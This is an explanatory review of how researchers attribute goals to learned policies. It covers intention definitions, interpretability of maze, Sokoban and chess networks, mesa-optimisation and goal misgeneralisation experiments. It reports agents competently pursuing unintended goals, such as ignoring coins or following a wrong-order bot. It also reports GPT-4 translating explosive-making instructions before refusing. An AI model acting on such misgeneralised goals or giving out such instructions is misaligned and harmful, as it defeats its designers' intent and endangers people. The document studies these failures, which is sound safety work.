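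An observer can apply this to the red-door table by assigning it a utility of 1 for reaching the door and a belief that red things are doors. Following the table yields 1. Stepping away from red would also yield 1 if reaching the door were guaranteed, so the table intends to reach the door. But the observer could equally have assigned the utility to touching red, and would then have concluded that the table intends to touch red. These definitions identify which outcomes matter to an agent given its beliefs and utilities. They don't require the agent to plan, but they can't identify the goal of a table that stores neither beliefs nor utilities.

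Ward and colleagues therefore also define a behavioural version, which draws on Kenton and colleagues and needs no utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If the system does, it intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain.

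They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the player should collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level ignores a coin placed right in front of it and carries on to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stops heading for the end when a coin is nearby, so it did intend to get the coin. These conclusions are sensible, but both agents had fixed parameters during the tests. In the formal definition, a policy is a function from observations to actions, and moving the coin changes what the agent sees without changing that function. On a strict reading, neither agent adapts its policy, so neither intends anything. Ward and colleagues get their result by counting a change of course as a change of policy, and they acknowledge that such systems may not precisely fit their definition of an agent.

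Even on this looser reading, the red-door table has no intention. If a conveyor belt carries the agent to the red thing whatever the agent does, the table still outputs a step towards red. This is weak evidence, however, because there is no penalty for stepping. The twin that plans might also keep stepping, since both of its options now score 1. To tell them apart, the observer would have to let both agents stand still and penalise each step. A twin whose score included the penalty would then stop, while the table would still output steps towards red.

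Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose parameters were fixed but which could respond to changes in its prompt. They told it to get the user to say "banana" once. It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and kept hinting when the user said "apple". By their test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the same test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. Such side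 effects are hard to avoid when a system can only be told about a change through its prompt.

Other definitions don't require adaptation, so they apply directly to a frozen policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) assumes an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment, and defines it as intending to reach a set of states if, from every starting state, its policy reaches that set with the highest probability any policy could achieve. Under this definition, the red-door table intends to reach red in a corridor with normal controls, and in training it also intends to reach the door. With swapped controls, it intends to reach the end away from red, although the table hasn't changed. As it stands, the definition also counts unreachable states as intended, because every policy has the same zero probability of reaching them. Ward and colleagues wanted to remove this problem.

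Legal accounts also require little planning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about and act because of that belief. The paper argues that an agent trained with a reward for the result could be said to want it. It argues that the other two conditions might hold because experience shaped the policy to choose actions that make the result more likely, but concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. The paper also infers what the policy wants from what training rewarded, and the red-door table is a counterexample to that inference if wanting is supposed to predict behaviour.

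*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids that step by applying Ward and colleagues' definition to the algorithm's design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. For the red-door policy, reaching the door is therefore intentional and walking to the red box is an accident. The intention belongs to whoever set up the training.

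## What internal evidence adds when there is no search

When two goals fit a policy's behaviour equally well, a natural next step is to look inside the policy. The red-door table has nothing to look at beyond its two rows. But a neural network that takes exactly the same steps would work from a picture of the corridor, through several layers, and researchers could read and edit what happens in between. Even if the network never compares options, it might contain any of four things that people could mistake for a goal, or reasonably call one:

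| What the network contains | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|
| A feature that tracks the goal object | A number that is positive when red is on the right and negative when it is on the left |
| An implicit model of the environment | Information about where each command takes the agent |
| A stored plan | "Step right three times", fixed at the start and then carried out |
| A swappable goal | A stored colour, currently red; the network heads for whatever has that colour |

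None of these is an internal objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because without search there are no candidates to score. But an internal objective is useful to an observer because it identifies what the system is aiming at, and because changing it changes the aim. Only the swappable goal has both properties. A policy that avoids red needs the tracking feature as much as one that seeks red. A model of the environment would serve any goal equally well. A plan predicts the next few steps, but "step right three times" could be a way to reach the door, the red thing or the wall.

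### When a representation is a goal

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as representations with two properties. They control behaviour, directing it towards whatever makes the goal more likely, and they combine with other goals and new knowledge. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon without getting injured trains more gradually than one who only wants to finish, and takes up stretching after learning that it prevents injuries. Psychologists use the second property to tell goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal.

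The two properties are a good test for the swappable goal in the table above, although Abel and Ho don't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. If someone overwrites the stored colour with blue, the network walks to the blue door. If someone then swaps the controls, it walks away from blue, even when told about the swap. The stored colour therefore controls behaviour but doesn't combine with new knowledge. The four-row lamp table, by contrast, works with swapped controls when the lamp is on, but it has no separate entry for "red" that anyone could change to "blue".

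A network could have a stored colour and a lamp, and look up its command from the two together. With two colours and one lamp, this only makes the lookup table slightly longer, and calling the colour an objective seems generous. But if one stored item kept directing behaviour correctly across many objects and many kinds of new information, it would do most of what people expect a goal to do, with or without search. That seems enough to call it an internal objective in an extended sense.

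Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal representation from its meaning. They suggest that two representations mean the same goal if they rank policies the same way. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, although the second is an easier starting point for a plan. So finding a different representation inside a network doesn't always mean finding a different goal.

Some goals also can't take the form that most attribution methods look for. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that some divisions of policies into good and bad do not correspond to any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. In the corridor, for example, suppose a policy is good if it always goes the same way, whichever way that is. The two good policies, "always left" and "always right", together use each combination of observation and step exactly once, and so do the two bad ones,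 "towards red" and "away from red". Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the good policies can't both score higher than both of the bad ones. An agent with this goal might settle on "always left", and an observer who saw only its behaviour would conclude that it likes the left.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for a goal inside a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters. The training mazes always had a piece of cheese somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling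 for the walking distance, which suggests that the network responds to cheese that looks close.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels have activations that mark the location of the cheese. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the network's preferred move in 40% of mazes, measured at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations in these 128 channels to a large positive value was often enough to send the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

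Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The edits redirect the policy, but it is less clear that they change its goal. After an edit, the network behaves as though the cheese were somewhere else. A network whose goal was still cheese would do the same if its information about the cheese's location were wrong. If the goal were swappable, someone could replace "cheese" with another object without changing the network's information about locations.

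They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were none. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting that vector did not repel it. These asymmetries would be odd if each vector only set the strength of a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time did produce both effects, though, which is at least a little like combining goals.

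### Checking that there is no search

The maze network seems to follow features without planning, but researchers have sometimes expected this of networks that turned out to plan. One such network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Its training was model-free, so it was given no model of the game or planning routine. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, nevertheless found a plan in its activations that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation before it commits to a move.

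A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network builds this plan. Certain channels in the network's memory stand for directions. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one or a few squares at a time. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

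Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the network take a different move that the researchers had chosen 88.1% of the time. The network therefore uses the plan to choose moves, so the plan is more than an observer's interpretation of the activations.

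Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, with the path activations as its learned measure of value. There is good evidence that the network performs search in the sense of the 2019 definition, since it generates candidate paths, compares them and keeps one. The evidence that it explicitly represents an objective is weaker, because the activations record the current state of the plan as well as how good it is. Either way, the fact that its designers hadn't built in search was not enough to conclude that the network performs none.

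Orseau and colleagues used AlphaGo's policy network as an example of a purely reactive system that plays well. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, also combines a policy network with an external tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela's policy network without that search and found that in some positions it represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. AlphaGo's network has a different design and may not look ahead, but the fact that it chooses a move in one pass doesn't show that it is purely reactive.

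Finding look-ahead in a network isn't enough to predict what it will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's policy network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move appears at a middle layer and then disappears, so the network plays a different move. The look-ahead works normally in these positions, but most of the winning moves involve a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favour safe play. Steering the network away from safety led it to find the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

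Leela's network also has a second output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. So in nearly all of these positions the network did not pick the move it rated most likely to win, although someone who had found this output and the look-ahead might reasonably have expected it to. Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the training target as the cause, since it would have put almost all of its weight on the winning move. An evaluation inside a network is therefore a guide to behaviour only if it controls the choice of action, and in these positions something else overrides it.

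### A world model that nobody has to consult

An implicit model of the environment is the only item in the table that researchers can sometimes find without examining the network's internals. *General agents contain world models* proves that a sufficiently capable agent's responses to goals determine such a model. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the environment's dynamics don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent is given a goal as an instruction and follows a deterministic policy for it. The agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to $n$ successive subgoals must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

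The extraction works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent will make $m$ attempts, returning to $s$ after each one. Its goal is either to press button A first and then reach $s'$ at most $k$ times, or to press button B first and then reach $s'$ more than $k$ times. The agent can't change $p$, so it does best to pick the more likely option, and its first press shows which one it picked. The observer repeats this for each $k$ from 0 to $m$ and notes where the agent switches from B to A. The switch happens near the median number of successes, which is close to $mp$.

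Take the mouse on ice, which ends up on the right with probability 0.75 when it chooses right, and let it make ten attempts. The chance of more than seven successes is 0.53, so an optimal agent presses B when $k=7$. The chance of more than eight is only 0.24, so it presses A when $k=8$. The proof's estimate for nearly optimal agents subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of attempts, which gives $7.5/10=0.75$. The exact match is partly luck. In general, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

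$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten attempts make a goal with 21 subgoals, so for a perfect agent the guaranteed error is about 0.14. This error is smaller for agents that can handle longer goals.

The result seems fairly robust. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the extracted model fell at about the predicted rate, even though the trained agent broke the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see everything, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. *General agents contain world models* proves that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal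 anything about the probabilities.

However, the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model. A planner could work out the best action for every possible goal and history, write them all in a table and then delete itself. The table would pass every test in the theorem, and the observer could recover each probability from its entries, although the table never predicts anything. *General agents contain world models* states explicitly that its proof establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

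The theorem doesn't show that the agent has an objective of its own either. The observer supplies the goal and uses the agent's response to infer the environment, whereas IRL uses the environment and the behaviour to infer the goal. The theorem doesn't apply to the red-door table, because the table doesn't accept instructions.

The method could still help to separate mistakes from goals, because it recovers an agent's own model of the world, even a wrong one, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. Suppose someone tells an agent to reach a red object, and it walks away from the object after the controls have changed. Its answers to further either-or questions could show whether it is acting as if the controls had not changed.

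### Reading a language model's activations

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from activations, compares three ways of producing a policy: drawing one at random, drawing random rewards and solving for a good policy, and doing the same with sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. A policy's goal-directedness is measured by the probability of getting it from a method that starts with rewards, divided by the probability of drawing it at random. In the corridor, this ratio depends on the class of rewards. Random rewards for particular steps produce each of the four tables equally often, so the ratio is 1 for all of them. Random rewards for touching red produce only "towards red" and "away from red", so the ratio is 2 for those two and 0 for the others.

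To apply this to a language model, the researchers fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from a single random token in each text, as a stand-in for sparse rewards, and others from every token. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell the two kinds apart. It also correctly ordered models trained on a different set of problems by whether they had learned from one token, ten tokens or all tokens. This shows that the training method leaves a detectable trace. But both kinds of model were learning the same maths, so the trace probably doesn't measure how far a model pursues a goal, and it doesn't identify which goal.

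Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific contents in GPT-OSS-20B, partly because of doubts like Rajcic and Søgaard's about measuring goals from behaviour alone. They first compared its moves with optimal play in grids of different sizes. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so it wasn't just favouring certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

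Tests with keys that opened nothing were more revealing. In the test already mentioned, most of the model's non-optimal moves were toward such a key. Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Taking the route past the key doesn't conflict with the goal in the prompt, so a test that only counted optimal moves would not detect the preference for the key.

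The small network that decoded the model's map of the maze was one of several probes that they trained to read information from its activations. Each model response includes written reasoning before the move, so they could compare activations from before and after it:

| What the probe decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

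Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. The first five moves of a plan were much harder to read, with at most 7.3% accuracy before reasoning, though guessing would be right only about 0.1% of the time. The activations therefore contain a rough map that includes the goal's position, and traces of a plan. As the model reasons, the map becomes harder to read and the next move becomes easier. A linear probe recovered much less of the map, which raises the usual question of how much of the result comes from the probe rather than the activations.

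To see whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once always did. So no single layer they tested contains the information in a form they could swap. Even a successful edit would not have given the model a new goal, because these edits, like those to the maze network, concern where things are.

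The easiest part of this system to swap is the prompt, a plain-English instruction to reach the goal square. If someone replaced it with an instruction to collect keys, the model would combine the new instruction with what it has learned about grids. This comes close to Abel and Ho's description of a goal, although the useless key shows that the prompt isn't the only thing that directs the model's moves. But GPT-OSS-20B can compare routes in its written reasoning before it chooses a move, so it isn't a clean case of a policy without search, and the experiment can't show how much goal-directed behaviour would remain without that reasoning.

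### Which ties internals can break

Suppose a network has learned the red-door policy from pictures in which every door is red. It might be using the colour, the shape or both. Researchers could find out by examining its features, but in this case it would be easier to show the frozen network a picture of a corridor with a blue door and see what it does. Internal evidence is more valuable when there are too many situations to test, or when nobody can imitate them convincingly.

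Internal evidence can also reveal that an apparent preference is a side effect. The Sokoban network usually takes the shorter of two routes, as one would expect from its training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to its target sooner. Using this finding, they got the network to take the longer of two routes. "Prefers short routes" and "takes whichever route connects first" fit its ordinary play about equally well, but only the second explains the result of the intervention.

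It is harder to choose between pairs of planner and reward that fit the policy equally well. An observer may want to know whether a network seeks red things, or seeks doors and mistakes red things for doors. If one part of the network identifies doors and another stores what to look for, the observer can edit each part separately and see which edit changes the destination. In a simpler network, a single connection may lead from "red on the left" to "step left". Both descriptions then fit that connection, and so does "tries to avoid red and always fails". Reading the network more accurately won't help the observer choose among the three, because the network doesn't have separate parts for its beliefs and its goals.

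## Competent failures that need no search

The red-door policy walks to a red box when the door is blue, although nothing in its table separates a belief from a goal. In 2019 and 2020 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI safety, used similar cases to argue that the idea of a mesa-optimiser was too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues had warned about learned systems that search for ways to achieve the wrong objective, but Barnett argued that a policy could fail just as competently without such a search. His agents were imaginary, but researchers have since trained many networks that fail in this way. They have mostly not checked whether those networks search.

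### Keys, chests and a switch statement

Barnett's 2019 example is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes have many chests and few keys, so the main difficulty is finding keys. A small feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output, could do well with a simple rule: move towards a key if one is visible, and otherwise follow the wall. In a maze with many keys and few chests, this network would keep collecting keys even after it had enough to open every chest.

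Someone watching would think the network was planning how to get as many keys as possible. Barnett accepted this as a good model of its behaviour but thought the rule was a better one. The network selects only at the very end, when it outputs the move with the highest number.

The 2019 definition of an optimiser excludes this network. Barnett thought it also excludes people, because they usually consider three or four options at most and probably have no explicit objective function in their brains. Hubinger and colleagues had nevertheless used humans as their main example. Barnett preferred to talk about malign generalisation, in which a system trained on one objective brings about something else in deployment, with results so bad that its designers would rather it had failed completely.

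In 2020 Barnett described a class of such agents. They identify which of several states the world is in, then run the routine for that state, like a switch statement in a program. One example is a lunar lander whose landing pad was always red in training. Its policy is the red-door table with one more row. If there is red ground to the left, it sets its left thruster to 45% and its right thruster to 50%. It reverses these settings if the red ground is to the right, and sets both to 35% if the red ground is directly below. A pair of flags really marks a landing pad, so when the pad is blue and a crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater.

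Barnett first called the lander "mistaken" about what counts as a landing pad, but then pointed out that one could equally say its goals conflict with ours. The lander located the red ground correctly, so we can't assume that more information about the world would correct its behavior.

The routines can also be far more sophisticated than thruster settings. One could prove theorems, and another could compute the fastest route to Paris. Barnett therefore saw no fundamental limit to how competent an agent that uses such routines could become.

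### Replies to Barnett

One reader asked whether computing the fastest route to Paris involves search. Barnett agreed that it does, but said the search isn't what goes wrong. Suppose the agent should have gone to Rome. Its route planner correctly finds the fastest way to Paris, and the fault lies in the rule that called the planner. An interpretability tool that identified the planner's objective would reveal nothing wrong with it.

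Hubinger thought that Barnett was just describing optimisation in which a switch statement determines the objective. An objective that comes in pieces can still be simple, and researchers could read the switch and then each piece. Barnett replied with the example of a person who must become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to state this rule than to say that the person maximises the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in the others. Barnett argued that, with enough special cases, talking about an objective is like saying that a calculator maximises the probability of producing the outputs its source code specifies.

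The calculator's objective is again the trivial reward $R_\pi$. Comparison with the calculator is a strong objection to giving the lander an objective for each branch, since those objectives would only repeat the thruster settings. The objection is weaker for the traveller, because "get to Paris" predicts thousands of steps, including detours around closed roads, and so is a useful description even if a crude rule selected that goal.

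Other objections concerned whether the examples were realistic. Hubinger accepted that simple agents could fail in this way but thought, without being certain, that capabilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous require optimisation. Another reader asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics work equally well. The lander was also a weak example of a catastrophe, since it lands safely in the crater. When someone asked for a realistic case, Barnett conceded that the 2019 argument hadn't adequately supported this point, and relied instead on the claim that humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimisers. This reply depends on the premise that humans don't search, which several of the critics did not accept.

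Rohin Shah agreed with most of Barnett's argument but thought that the intentional stance was already enough. For Shah, the risk is that a system's capabilities generalise while the objective we attribute to it under the intentional stance doesn't, and this has never depended on search. The definition does affect which remedies people try, because a tool for finding a stored objective doesn't help with a system that doesn't store one. A co-author of the 2019 paper was also willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, and to keep only the claim that their goals, however we describe them, generally differ from the reward. But this co-author thought that the term "malign generalisation" dropped too much, since it doesn't mention goals.

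Later research mostly adopted this middle position. Its usual name, goal misgeneralisation, was Shah's suggestion.

### The first experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels. They then changed one thing about the levels:

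| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent does in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere reachable | Generally ignores the coin and runs to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with two objects | The goal is a yellow diagonal line | There is a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Goes to the gem 89% of the time |
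| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

The 89% comes from 102 trials and leaves out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent is meant to collect lines. If its designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would be a success.

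In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. An agent that never saw such levels still got the coin slightly more often than it would have by ignoring it. Shah's team later repeated the experiment with a different network and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, which suggests this agent mostly ran into coins by accident.

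"Runs to the end" could mean that the agent moves right or that it seeks the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. Neither the policy nor the critic was tracking the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall while the policy moved right, so inferring the policy's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

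The Keys and Chests agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. A network that moves towards anything that looks like a key would make this mistake, whereas a planner trying to collect more keys could make it only if it misinterpreted the display. The mistake is therefore some evidence for Barnett's description of the rule.

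### Two definitions

For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation means that an agent scores badly after its environment changes, not because it has lost its skills but because it now seems to be pursuing some other reward $R'$. They call $R'$ the behavioural objective. Their formal definition draws on *Agents and Devices*. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of one run, and let

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

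be its probability averaged over agents that pursue various rewards $R$ and over mechanical rules $d$, with prior weights $\eta$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories in the test environment. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which rewards the policy is probably pursuing.

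The definition therefore depends, like that method, on which goals and rules the observer considers. If the red-door policy takes ten steps towards a red box while the door is blue, its test reward is 0, and the definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation because the earlier figures are $1/11$ for agents and $1/36$ for devices. If the mechanical rules can include "step towards red", the two figures are equal and the same behaviour doesn't count.

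*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues also don't define what counts as low reward. Their formal definition, unlike their informal one, doesn't require the policy to pursue a reward other than the intended one. So an agent that chased the coin sensibly through levels where the coin was almost impossible to reach would meet the formal definition.

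Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learning system. It uses two terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch.
- Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without tuning.

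Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the test setting, the model can achieve the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues add that the model doesn't need an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

The words "some other goal" in this definition rely on attributing a goal to the model. Taken literally, they add nothing, because every model does well at the task of behaving as it does. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing only examples in which the model scores nearly as well as possible on a *non-trivial* task.

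The two definitions can disagree about the red-door policy. Suppose the door is blue, a red box stands at one end of the corridor, and their positions are independent. The policy's only input is which side the red box is on, so tuning couldn't make it find the door reliably. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the policy isn't capable of achieving the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't have this condition, so the failure can count as goal misgeneralisation under it. If the door and the box are instead always at opposite ends, reversing both rows of the table would solve the task. But with only four possible tables, learning from scratch is about as quick as tuning, so it is unclear whether the policy counts as capable.

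Shah and colleagues' clearest example uses another team's agent, which must visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agent trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, around obstacles and from one wrong sphere to the next, and did far worse than a random policy. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it could see the penalties it was getting.

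Another example is Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model has to ask for before answering. It also did well with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. This is a much less substantial goal than following a partner, since the model has only one way to pursue it, and "the first reply is a question" predicts the behaviour just as well.

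### Whether these networks searched

Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks with no memory of earlier frames, so any search would have to fit into the single pass that produces a move. A single pass can include some look-ahead, as the chess networks show, but Langosco and colleagues didn't test for it, and they write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Mini and colleagues looked inside a network trained on mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and found what looked more like following features than comparing plans.

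Shah and colleagues also say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without explicit search, but they don't examine the internals of their networks. Their CoinRun agent had a recurrent memory, and the agent that followed the bot had to remember the order of the spheres after the bot left. The Sokoban network, which also had a memory, turned out to plan, so these two agents are less convincing examples of policies without search.

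A policy that someone can read in full, like the lander or the red-door table, is therefore still the best proof that such failures don't require search. The experiments show that ordinary training often produces the same kind of failure in much larger networks. They aren't evidence against Hubinger's objection that seriously dangerous capabilities may require search, because none of these agents was dangerous.

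### More recent experiments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralisation with the coin, but newer experiments show more about when it happens. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often training must include levels that distinguish the intended goal from its rival. In one environment, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. They put the cheese elsewhere in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, and varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

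With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. The threshold was about the same in a new version of Keys and Chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish, an $\alpha$ of 1% was enough to stop the mouse from going to the dish instead of the cheese.

They also prove a theorem that helps explain these results. If the return on each level is between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the rival goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops at a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, so if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it could stop at one that pursues the rival goal perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy computes, so it applies to both lookup tables and planners. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between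 goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training the agent on the levels where its return is furthest below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst on the levels where this failure shows, so it trains on more of them. In the maze with the corner, every version of this method worked when $\alpha$ was 1%. The strongest version, which calculates the best possible return for each level exactly, worked well in all three environments at every non-zero $\alpha$ they tried, but the weaker versions sometimes failed.

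Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when its training fits two possible goals equally well. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, and trained some of these agents in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

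The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. Excluding near ties, these predictions were right for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The scores are a better kind of attribution than $R_\pi$ because they are few and predict choices that were not used to compute them. The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers and one more hidden layer, which leaves little room for a long search.

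Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went by colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. The networks and objects were different, so the results don't conflict, but they show how hard it would be to predict whether a network will follow a red door's colour or its shape. Training history also mattered. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked.

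### Telling competent failure from breakdown

It helps to distinguish competent failure from breakdown because they can need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a policy that plans using a world model and a learned reward. Improving the world model will probably make the policy break down less often, but if the learned reward is wrong, it will also make the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal.

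An observer can separate the two without looking inside the policy. The observer lists goals that the policy achieved in training, including the intended one, and then builds new situations in which these goals conflict, with new layouts and starting positions so that a memorised route won't work. For each goal, the observer calculates a version of Everitt and colleagues' ratio, which divides the policy's improvement over a random policy by the best possible policy's improvement over it.

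A score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than chance. If the intended goal's score is low and another goal's score is close to 1, the failure is competent. If every score is low, the policy has broken down, at least as far as the listed goals can show. For the red-door policy the scores are:

| Corridor | Reach the door | Reach red | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door, as in training | 1 | 1 | Works as intended |
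| Blue door, red box at the opposite end | −1 | 1 | Competent failure |
| Red door, swapped controls | −1 | −1 | Breakdown |
| Red door, sensor reports a random side | 0 | 0 | Breakdown |

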